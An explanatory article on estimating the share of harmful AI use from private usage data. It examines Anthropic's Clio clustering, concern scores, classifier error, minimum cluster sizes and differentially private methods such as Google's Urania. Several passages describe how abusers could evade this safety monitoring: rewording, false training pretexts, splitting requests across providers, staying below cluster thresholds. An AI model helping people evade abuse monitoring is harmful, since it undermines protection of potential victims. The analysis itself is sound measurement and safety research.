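# Measuring what share of AI use is harmful from privacy-preserving usage data

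## What a share of harmful use is and who can count it

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, hold records of what people ask and what the systems answer. These records are called usage data, and several companies now publish statistics from them, including on fraud, hacking and other abuse. The share of harmful use, or prevalence, is the fraction of all use of a given system in a given period that is harmful. It is hard to measure because the companies hold the records, the records are private, and harmful use is rare.

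Even AI companies cannot simply read the conversations they hold. *Clio*, a paper from Anthropic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), gives several reasons. Users share personal and business secrets, reviewers would face repetitive and sometimes distressing material, and no team could keep up with millions of messages a day. Competitors could also learn about a company's customers from anything it published.

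Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, and that everyone else must choose between the labs' own analyses and public datasets that lean toward casual use. That spring, the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use about 250,000 conversations to study their own questions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the groups received totals and summaries but no conversations, and the samples excluded business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, the interface for software developers.

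So readers largely have to take the published figures on trust. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of company reporting in the journalist Eileen Guo's article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) points out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention erotic content, which other evidence shows to be common, though the companies may have included it in a broader category. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, lists use and impact after release among the subjects companies disclose least about. Partnership on AI, which tracks what companies disclose, rated leading companies' sharing of usage information "significant" but their reporting of incidents and policy violations only "moderate".

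The small public collections are a poor substitute because harmful conversations are rare. Reuel's own project, the AI Observatory, pooled 24,521 conversations from seven datasets. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the whole collection would contain two or three harmful conversations, and someone who read 1,000 conversations at random would have a 90% chance of finding none.

### The fraction

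The share of harmful use is the number of harmful units divided by the number of all units, for a given product and period. Someone has to choose what each of these terms covers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that makes these choices explicit: among S that O, how many R per T? S is the subject (people, accounts, conversations), O is the opportunity for harm, R is the harmful event and T is the period.

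Their worked case also shows why a share is useful alongside a count. They estimated that when US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million out of 4 million conversations in 2024, and about 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. The count rose by two thirds while the share fell from 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because the researchers found no public source with complete counts, so they extrapolated from OpenAI's figures to all chatbots.

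### Four meanings of "harmful"

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot to write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or money. One is a criminal, one is a security trainer who wants to test a company's staff, and one is a novelist whose plot needs such an email. The chatbot writes all three. Another criminal then asks for one, and the chatbot refuses.

| Request | Breaks the rules? | Harmful intention? | Usable email handed over? | Harm in the world? |
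|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, answered | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone takes the bait |
| Criminal, refused | If the rules cover attempts | Yes | No | None from this reply |
| Security trainer, answered | Depends on the wording | No | Yes | None expected |
| Novelist, answered | Depends on the wording | No | Yes | None expected |

These four requests involve between one and four policy violations, two harmful intentions, three usable phishing emails and at most one harm. Each of these counts could be the numerator of a "share of harmful use".

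A policy violation is use that breaks a company's own rules, whether or not anyone comes to harm. An Anthropic usage policy, since replaced, banned generating content for phishing and listed it beside scams and spam. A strict reader could apply that wording to the trainer and even to the novelist. Violations are the easiest of the four things to count, since the company wrote the rules and can check conversations against them. But when a company rewrites its rules, its share of violations changes even if people use the AI the same way, and shares from companies with different rules can't be compared.

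Intention is harder to determine because a record contains only what a person typed. Tamkin and colleagues concede that their method cannot determine it. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of test prompts in which the task stays fixed and only the apparent purpose changes, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. The researchers know the purpose of each prompt because they wrote it in. In real use, a criminal can copy the trainer's wording and leave an identical record.

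Analysts can at least see in the record what the model provided, though harmful help comes in degrees. Uppaal and colleagues sort answers to ambiguous prompts into refusals, general answers on the risky topic, concrete help with a safer version of the task, and direct answers. The general answers were unsafe surprisingly often, and steering the person to a safer task worked much better. A count of harmful requests will therefore differ from a count of harmful replies, and the gap can be large. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations contained toxic text from the user and 3.0% to 5.8% contained toxic text from the chatbot, depending on the detection software.

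Real-world harm mostly happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group that the company links to Russian espionage used Claude to set up and run phishing campaigns, and took mail records from at least eight organisations. An ordinary sample of conversations would rarely reveal these thefts. Even when the harm is known, some of it might have happened without AI. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm an attacker does with AI compared with what they would have done without it, and chat logs don't show that difference.

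### What to divide by

Messages, conversations, accounts and people are all reasonable units, and the choice among them can change the measured share of harmful use by a factor of thousands. For example, an invented service has 10,000 accounts that together send a million messages in a month. Ten of the accounts send half of the messages. One criminal uses software to run all ten, in conversations of 100 messages each, and every message they send is harmful. The other 9,990 accounts each belong to a different harmless person, and their conversations are five messages long.

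| Unit | Harmful | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 9,991 | 0.01% |
| Accounts | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Conversations | 5,000 | 105,000 | 4.8% |
| Messages | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |

The 50% share by message is a maximum, because it assumes that every message the criminal sends is harmful. If only one in ten were harmful, spread evenly across the criminal's conversations, that share would drop to 5%. The shares by conversation, account and person would stay the same, because a single harmful message is enough to make any of them count as harmful.

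Real usage can be nearly this lopsided. Gupta and colleagues looked for requests for fiction in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Fiction made up 34% of the English conversations, but 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of it. When the researchers allowed only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. Fiction is not harmful use, but a few heavy users can raise the measured share of harmful use in the same way.

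The harmful share is often higher when counted by conversation than by message. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) covers hostile, sexual and manipulative messages that users send to chatbots. In its data, 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations were flagged by at least one detector.

Some behaviour looks harmless in any single conversation but is harmful when many conversations are taken together. Tamkin and colleagues describe a group of accounts that kept asking Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a share calculated by conversation would have counted none of them as harmful. Together, though, the accounts were breaking the rules through coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed them.

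Most readers have people in mind as the unit, but people are the unit companies can least observe. One person may hold several accounts, and a family or an office may share one. People are even harder to count in public datasets. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users over time, treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution. Gupta and colleagues merged 12,947 addresses into an estimated 10,082 users by matching similar prompts from the same region.

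The share can also depend on the length of the period. Suppose 0.1% of accounts do something harmful in any given week. If they are the same accounts every week, the share over a year is still 0.1%. If a new random 0.1% does so each week, the yearly share is about 5%.

Social media companies faced the denominator problem earlier. Facebook (2019) defined prevalence as a fraction of views rather than posts, reasoning that content does harm by being seen, so a post with a million views counts a million times. The company compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. This definition works poorly for chatbots because a reply usually has one reader, and a phishing email harms recipients whose number the company running the chatbot does not know.

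### Misuse against others and harm to the user

The victim in the phishing example is someone outside the conversation, while the person at risk in the self-harm example from Mengesha and colleagues is the user. Fraudsters and people in distress call for quite different responses, so they need separate counts rather than a combined percentage.

Harm to the user is also harder to assign to any unit. In the Microsoft paper *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that psychological harm can build up over many exchanges and depends on circumstances missing from the record. An affectionate reply may be harmless to one person but part of a damaging pattern for another. The paper proposes counting risky behaviour by the AI, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company, without making claims about who was harmed.

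OpenAI's published figures are similarly indirect. Gizmodo reported the company's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate measures signs of distress rather than misuse, and it does not establish that ChatGPT caused the distress.

### Flags are not harms

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so counting the harmful ones requires a classifier, a program (often a language model) that labels each conversation as harmful or not. It misses some harmful conversations and flags some harmless ones. For example, a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations might include 100 that are truly harmful.

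| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 |

Recall is the fraction of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. In total, the classifier flags 1,079 conversations, more than ten times the number that are actually harmful, because there are so many harmless conversations that even 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones. Statisticians can correct for this if they know both rates accurately, which is hard for rare harms.

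A classifier's performance on one category is also a poor guide to its performance on another. The classifier that Gupta and colleagues used had a recall of 94% for fiction but only 69% for sexually explicit material. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of explicit text.

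Detectors can give very different results on the same material. Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat, and the share flagged for at least one risky behaviour ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%. They do not present any of these figures as an estimate of prevalence. They checked only some of the flagged replies by hand, so they cannot tell how much the detectors missed.

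A conversation can be correctly flagged as high risk without being misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic searched contractors' conversations for dangerous biology, and a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The proportion of testers is unusually high among contractors compared with ordinary customers, but anyone who took 1,197 for a count of would-be attackers would have been badly misled.

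### Three ways of counting

Conversation analysis uses software to group a large sample of records by topic, as Anthropic's Clio does, or to label each one as harmful or harmless. Case investigation starts from a suspicious lead. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes working out what the person did and who they were, then banning the accounts. Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse". Account counting adds up the accounts that a company has banned or found to be stolen, such as the 832 that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks.

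## Grouping conversations by topic without reading them

In December 2024 Anthropic published the first full description of how an AI company can survey its users' conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic called its system Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio groups a large sample of conversations into clusters by meaning and gives each cluster a title. Staff look at the titles and sizes of the clusters instead of the conversations.

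The main advantage of grouping conversations by topic is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. Safety tests and classifiers cover the kinds of abuse their makers thought of, and Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to find the others. They compare it to Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for without showing any one person's searches.

### One conversation, step by step

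Suppose a user tells Claude that she runs IT for a dental practice, and gives its name and town. She asks for an email that looks as if it came from the payroll company and gets staff to type in their passwords. She says it's for a training exercise. Claude drafts the email, then redrafts it when she asks for a more urgent tone.

Clio can sample conversations at random, which gives each one the same chance of being included, or it can sample Claude's replies at random and keep the conversations they came from. With the second method, a conversation with 50 replies is about 50 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply. If abusers hold longer conversations than other people, this makes abuse look more common. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations for their list of popular tasks and replies for their comparison of languages.

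A small, cheap version of Claude then reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Each answer is called a "facet". One facet is the user's request, in at most two sentences and without names. In this example, it might be "write a simulated phishing email for staff security training". Another is the language, and a simple program counts the turns. The name of the practice, the town and the email itself are not passed on. The model is instructed to assume "neither good nor bad faith", so its summary will probably repeat the user's stated purpose, whether or not it is true.

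Next, software turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clio uses a freely available model that produces 768 numbers for each summary. These work like map coordinates, but in 768 dimensions instead of two. The model was trained on over a billion pairs of texts to place texts with similar meanings close together, even when their wording differs. For example, "Draft a fake invoice notice to test employees" should be close to the dental practice's summary and far from "suggest a recipe for lentil soup".

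K-means clustering then divides the points into k groups, with k chosen by the analyst. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these steps until no point changes group. Each round reduces the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres, though the final grouping doesn't always have the lowest possible sum.

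A simple example has six summaries on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 13, with k set to 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2.

| Round | Centres | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 8, 9, 13 |
| 2 | 1 and 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 13 |
| 3 | 2 and 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 13 |

Nothing changes in the third round, so the algorithm stops. Suppose the summaries at 8 and 9 describe staff training emails and the one at 13 describes a real attack on a bank's customers. The algorithm groups the attack with the training emails because there is no third centre.

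In a real run, k can be in the thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster. Their cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, or 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations.

A larger version of Claude writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It sees 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, so that it can distinguish the cluster from similar ones. The dental practice's cluster might be titled "Write simulated phishing emails for employee security training".

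Thousands of titles are too many to browse easily, so Clio also groups the clusters. It embeds their titles and descriptions, uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the one that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The phishing cluster might go under "Develop cybersecurity training and defences", which might go under "Help with IT and software".

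In the last step, Clio shows the analyst the clusters as a map, with related ones near each other, or as a tree of nested titles. She can colour the map by language or by how often Claude refused. The map is only for browsing and doesn't affect the counts. In the research version, she can't open the underlying conversations. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts and removes titles that might identify someone, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information despite these protections.

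Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs only $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, including $45 for reading and summarising them. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), and longer ones would cost more.

### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps by hand and then tested the whole pipeline on invented conversations. Raters compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones, which helps in finding abuse but biases topic counts towards harm. The researchers also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't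 clearly belong there.

For the full test, they wrote 20 ordinary categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics within each category, then conversations on those topics. This produced 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts without access to the categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

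Tamkin and colleagues repeated the test with 19,488 transcripts on 18 concerning topics, including illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which affected both Clio's performance and the quality of the invented transcripts, and partly to overlap between categories such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

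These are good results for a tool that sorts conversations by topic. They are much less reassuring about misuse that is rare or disguised, partly because none of the test categories was rare. The ordinary categories averaged nearly 1,000 transcripts each, about 5% of the total, so a few misplaced ones make little difference.

Suppose instead that one of 20 categories holds only 100 out of 100,000 conversations. If Clio still gets 94% right and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong categories, it will correctly assign 94 conversations to the rare category and add about 315 that belong elsewhere, making the category look about four times as large as it is. Real errors won't be spread evenly, so the true distortion could be larger or smaller, but an overall accuracy of 94% doesn't rule out a distortion of this size.

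The test also didn't measure how Clio handles people who disguise their purpose. A model wrote the test conversations on assigned topics, so the text contained the topic Clio had to identify, and nobody pretended to be a security trainer. A fraudster who tells the dental practice's story will get the same summary as a real IT manager, and therefore the same embedding and cluster. In the test, this would count as correct because the topic is right.

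The accuracy figures also apply only to identifying what a conversation is about. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns against citing them to support clusters based on judgements of Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the 2024 tests did not cover such judgements.

### Scoring clusters for harm

A cluster's title suggests what people wanted, but safety staff also need to know which clusters to worry about. Clio uses Claude to give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. The instructions give a friendly chat about favourite books as an example of a 1, a heated but civil debate about politics as a 2, possible self-harm as a 4, and explicit threats of violence or illegal activities as a 5. Averaging the scores in each cluster makes the worrying areas easy to see on a map.

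The scale uses one score for both misuse against others and harm to the user, so a cluster of people in despair and a cluster of people planning fraud could have the same average. An average also hides how the scores are distributed. A cluster in which every conversation scores 2 probably has no serious problem, but a cluster in which three quarters score 1 and a quarter score 5 may have one, and both average 2.

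To check the scores, people rated the same 200 conversations that the researchers had used to test the summaries. Claude's scores and the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that they put the conversations in exactly the same order. But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of the 200. Raters agree on an order more easily when a sample has many conversations at both ends of the scale, and in ordinary traffic nearly all conversations are harmless.

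Tamkin and colleagues then compared the scores with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers on 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024. A cluster's average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the fraction of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, so each measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other.

Where the classifiers flagged many conversations but the concern score was low, the flags were probably false positives. These disagreements revealed the wrongly flagged résumés and Dungeons & Dragons statistics. The classifiers flagged résumés possibly because they are full of personal details, and Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to track people. The classifiers also flagged ordinary programming questions about security or networking and requests for help choosing a profile picture.

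Clusters with high concern scores but few flagged conversations suggested that the classifiers had missed harmful content. Besides translations of explicit text, Tamkin and colleagues name two clusters of fiction. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in one about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The second figure would mean that they missed 69% of the harmful role-play only if every conversation in the cluster broke the rules and every flag was correct, and the cluster's title isn't enough to establish either. A missing flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

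Tamkin and colleagues state openly that they treated the model's concern score as the truth and measured the classifiers against it, so the comparison depends on that score being right. If the score was too high for a cluster of dark but permitted fiction, the comparison would wrongly count this as a classifier failure. Errors that the score and the classifiers share would not show up at all. For example, when a fraudster convincingly claims that a request is for training, the conversation gets a low score and no flag, and the comparison counts that as agreement.

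A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of harm. If the classifiers had flagged only a tenth as many conversations in every cluster, the correlation would still have been 0.71. The figure therefore supports using concern scores to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how much harmful use there is.

### Abuse that appears only in groups

Clio worked best on abuse that no check on single conversations could have caught. In late September 2024, it found one large cluster of accounts that kept asking for search-engine keywords. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the accounts formed an automated network producing spam.

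Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure. Anthropic's rules prohibited the content, but the company doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also revealed several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

Simpler tools compare the wording of messages, so an abuser can evade them by rewording. Clio compares meanings, and Tamkin and colleagues report that it grouped together several abuse attempts whose formats would have evaded a search for matching text.

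The safety work used a different version of Clio from the one used for research. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link the results of safety runs to individual accounts. The safety version also keeps small clusters that the research version discards. Staff review suspicious clusters by hand, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because harmless users can easily end up in a suspicious one.

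Anthropic has also used Clio when it didn't know what to expect. In October 2024, when Claude first became able to operate a computer desktop, staff ran Clio on conversations in which it had done so. Anthropic also used Clio during the US election a few weeks later. A model first picked out the conversations related to US politics, and Clio clustered those. Most of the clusters were benign. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited at the time.

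It is hard to estimate the share of harmful use from cases like these. Tamkin and colleagues report the networks that Clio found but don't estimate how many it missed. They write that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, since mistakes in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could hide it. Clio is also not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and sends them to different companies' models may leave no pattern in any one company's data.

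### Why a map of topics is not a share

Adding up the conversations in clusters whose titles suggest harm and dividing by the total can give the wrong share of harmful use. The table illustrates this with an invented run over 100,000 conversations. Its last column shows information that an analyst would need but can't see.

| Cluster | Conversations | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Write simulated phishing emails for employee security training | 200 | 10 |
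| Write deceptive emails to obtain bank details | 100 | 70 |
| All other clusters | 99,700 | 120 |

The true share is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. An analyst who counts only the cluster about bank details gets 0.1%, and adding the training cluster gives 0.3%. Both figures are roughly right only by luck, because they leave out 120 of the 200 harmful conversations, which are scattered through clusters with innocent titles.

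Cluster titles tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are. Clio's instructions for naming broader categories include the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which makes sense for a tool meant to catch abuse. Anthropic admits in its guidance that the titles can "assume the worst", for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A title also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in its cluster, so a typical conversation is milder than the title suggests.

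This problem gets worse when a researcher asks a leading question. If the researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will report a problem in every one. The concern score avoids this because a harmless conversation can score 1.

Cluster sizes are also unstable, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same request in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters, and several small topics may end up in one cluster. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, cover several topics. If the dental practice's IT manager had also asked for help with a spreadsheet, her conversation could have counted as phishing or spreadsheets, but not both.

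Anthropic concludes that clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". To measure prevalence, it recommends asking the same multiple-choice question about every conversation and counting the answers. Clusters can then show what kinds of conversations fall under each answer.

Much of what Anthropic has built on Clio since 2024 works this way. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match conversations to the tasks in O\*NET, a standard American catalogue of jobs and what they involve. As a check, the researchers also assigned whole clusters to tasks, and found similar relative use of AI across broad groups of occupations. This is some evidence that clusters can measure broad topics, where a few misplaced conversations hardly matter, but it is not evidence that they can measure something that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.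 *Urania* (2025), by privacy researchers, also groups conversations by embedding and k-means, and adds a mathematical privacy guarantee.

Even when the possible answers are fixed, the results depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic reports that results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups in its 2026 pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

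The method can easily measure a large change in a common topic, such as elections. During the 2024 campaign, Anthropic used Clio to estimate that fewer than 1% of conversations touched on the election. About two thirds of those asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, and only a small proportion broke the rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which drew on 250,000 conversations over one week, reported that elections or voting were the subject of 0.51% of US conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that this share had passed 5% by Election Day, a tenfold rise that modest errors in sorting would not hide.

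The October analysis also found that about 0.002% of conversations broke Anthropic's election rules. That is only five conversations, even if all 250,000 were American. Five are too few to form a cluster in the research version, so a figure like this has to come from judging conversations one at a time, and five false alarms would double it.

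## How privacy protection changes what can be counted

The research version of Clio would not have shown those five election violations as a cluster, because it discards small groups to protect the people in them. This minimum group size is one of four privacy layers that Tamkin and colleagues describe, and each affects a count of harmful use differently.

### Clio's four layers

The first layer of privacy protection is a summary of each conversation, which is meant to leave out identifying details. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include information about a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In their test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries contained private information.

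Removing names from the summaries leaves every conversation in the count, but some lose the detail that made them harmful. Suppose 40 people each ask Claude for a hostile letter to the same local journalist. Any one letter could pass as ordinary criticism. Without the journalist's name, the summaries describe 40 people complaining about the press, and nobody can see that the letters are all aimed at one person.

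The second layer drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that each published finding represents what Anthropic calls "a meaningful diversity of users". Suppose 500 of a million conversations are harmful, a true share of 0.05%, and Clio sorts them into 100 clusters of five, one for each of 100 different schemes. If the minimum is 20 conversations, the second layer drops all 100 clusters and the published share is zero. If all 500 had concerned the same scheme, they could have formed one cluster, and the published share would have been 0.05%.

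In a real run, if clusters average 100 conversations, five harmful conversations will often end up inside a large harmless cluster, and the published share will still be zero. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone, so several schemes might appear together under one vague title. The minimum applies to accounts as well as conversations, so a single fraudster with 500 conversations would also be missing from the published results.

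Companies apply their minimums to different things. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which follows users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports every figure as an aggregate over more than 200 users. Read literally, this sets a minimum size for the group a percentage is calculated from, so the paper could still report that 6 out of 12,000 users did something. Anthropic applies its minimum to the category, so a category of six users would probably not appear.

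Anthropic suppresses small categories even in the multiple-choice questions it recommends for measuring prevalence. Readers can sometimes recover the missing number by subtraction. If 249,988 of 250,000 conversations are "not harmful", the suppressed category must contain the other 12. Anthropic accepts this as long as it reveals nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. But if the company publishes rounded percentages, readers will see 100% and won't be able to calculate the missing number.

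The third layer is the cluster's title and description, which Claude also writes without private details. The number of conversations stays the same, but readers have only this text to judge whether the conversations are harmful. A cluster of conversations about creating fake login pages for one small credit union might be titled "Create login pages for financial websites", which sounds like ordinary web design.

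In the fourth layer, a model scores each cluster description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. Descriptions of stalking or exposing someone's private life seem more likely than most to contain identifying details, so this audit may remove harmful clusters more often than harmless ones. The effect is probably small, because no description in the test on 5,000 conversations scored below 4.

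When Anthropic shared results with outside researchers in 2026, its staff also redacted or removed clusters that described how people got around Claude's safeguards. Depending on the study, this affected 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters they reviewed, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, and it shared most of the other misuse that the studies found. It made the changes to avoid helping abusers, but they leave the public knowing less about the misuse that got past the safeguards.

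### What the safety staff see

In its internal safety runs, Anthropic keeps small clusters, lets authorised staff trace results to accounts, and skips the final audit. In the example above, staff could see all 100 clusters of five and check whether the same few people were behind them. Anthropic also runs Clio on some traffic from software developers, while the results Tamkin and colleagues publish cover only the consumer service.

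The enforcement team and the public therefore see different data. Anthropic could ban accounts for 100 schemes in a month when its published clusters contained none of them, and both records would be accurate. When outside research finds violations, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety staff, but the researchers don't see the small clusters that the staff see.

The internal picture has gaps too, because Clio excludes some accounts, including trusted organisations whose agreements stop Anthropic from retaining their data.

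### Adding noise to a count

Minimum group sizes make it harder to learn about one person, but they don't guarantee privacy. Suppose a company publishes that exactly 12 conversations in a sample were harmful, and someone already knows whether each conversation except one was harmful. If 11 of the known conversations were harmful, that person can work out that the last one was too.

Differential privacy limits what the snoop can learn, usually by adding random noise. The published result must be nearly as likely with any one conversation in the data as without it. For two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E, the rule is:

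Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

M is the method that produces the result. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions and is zero for a simple count.

To protect a count, a company can add a random whole number z, chosen with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). With ε = 1, the published count is right 46% of the time and one too high 17% of the time. If a snoop knows that 11 conversations were harmful and thinks a twelfth is as likely to be harmful as not, a published count of 12 makes the snoop only 73% sure that the twelfth was harmful, since 46 / (46 + 17) ≈ 0.73.

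The table shows where the published count will fall at least 95% of the time.

| True count in a million | True share | Published count, ε = 1 | Published count, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0012% | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 497 to 503 | 470 to 530 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 49,997 to 50,003 | 49,970 to 50,030 |

The noise is the same size for every count, so it can obscure a count of 12 but hardly affects one of 50,000. Even the 500 harmful conversations that the minimum size removed can still be counted when noise is used instead. If the million conversations are a random sample, sampling variation could easily move that count by 40 in either direction, more than the noise does at either setting.

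The noise in these figures protects one conversation at a time. If one person may have held up to 100 conversations, protecting the person takes 100 times as much noise. With ε = 1, the count of 500 could then come out anywhere from about 200 to 800. The company could instead count each person once, which keeps the noise small but measures the share of people rather than the share of conversations.

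### Google's Urania

Adding noise to text is much harder than adding it to a number, and Tamkin and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using differential privacy in Clio. *Urania*, by researchers at Google, avoids the problem by reducing the text to counts of keywords.

Like Clio, Urania begins by summarising and embedding each conversation. It then finds cluster centres using a form of k-means with added noise, so that no single conversation can influence them much, and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It also adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters below a minimum size.

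For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of the summaries and picks up to five keywords per summary from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. A model then writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that this last step cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, because the model never sees the conversations.

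The fixed list seriously limits the search for rare harms. When the list comes from private conversations, a word has to appear in enough of them to be included, so words specific to a rare harm are likely to be missing. If "phishing" isn't on the list, the dental practice's request for a phishing email might produce the keywords "email", "security" and "training", and the description will probably leave out phishing.

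Clio's code is not public, so the researchers built a simplified version and compared it with Urania on public chatbot conversations. They measured the fraction of topics in the simplified version's descriptions that also appeared in Urania's. The values of ε below are totals for all the steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
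| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters also fell, from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high one. Between the very low and low settings, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not determine which. Conversations on rare topics are probably the ones left out.

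Even the "high" setting gives a fairly weak mathematical guarantee of privacy. With ε = 5, one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times for ε = 1. So Urania loses most of the topics well before it reaches the level of privacy in the simple count above.

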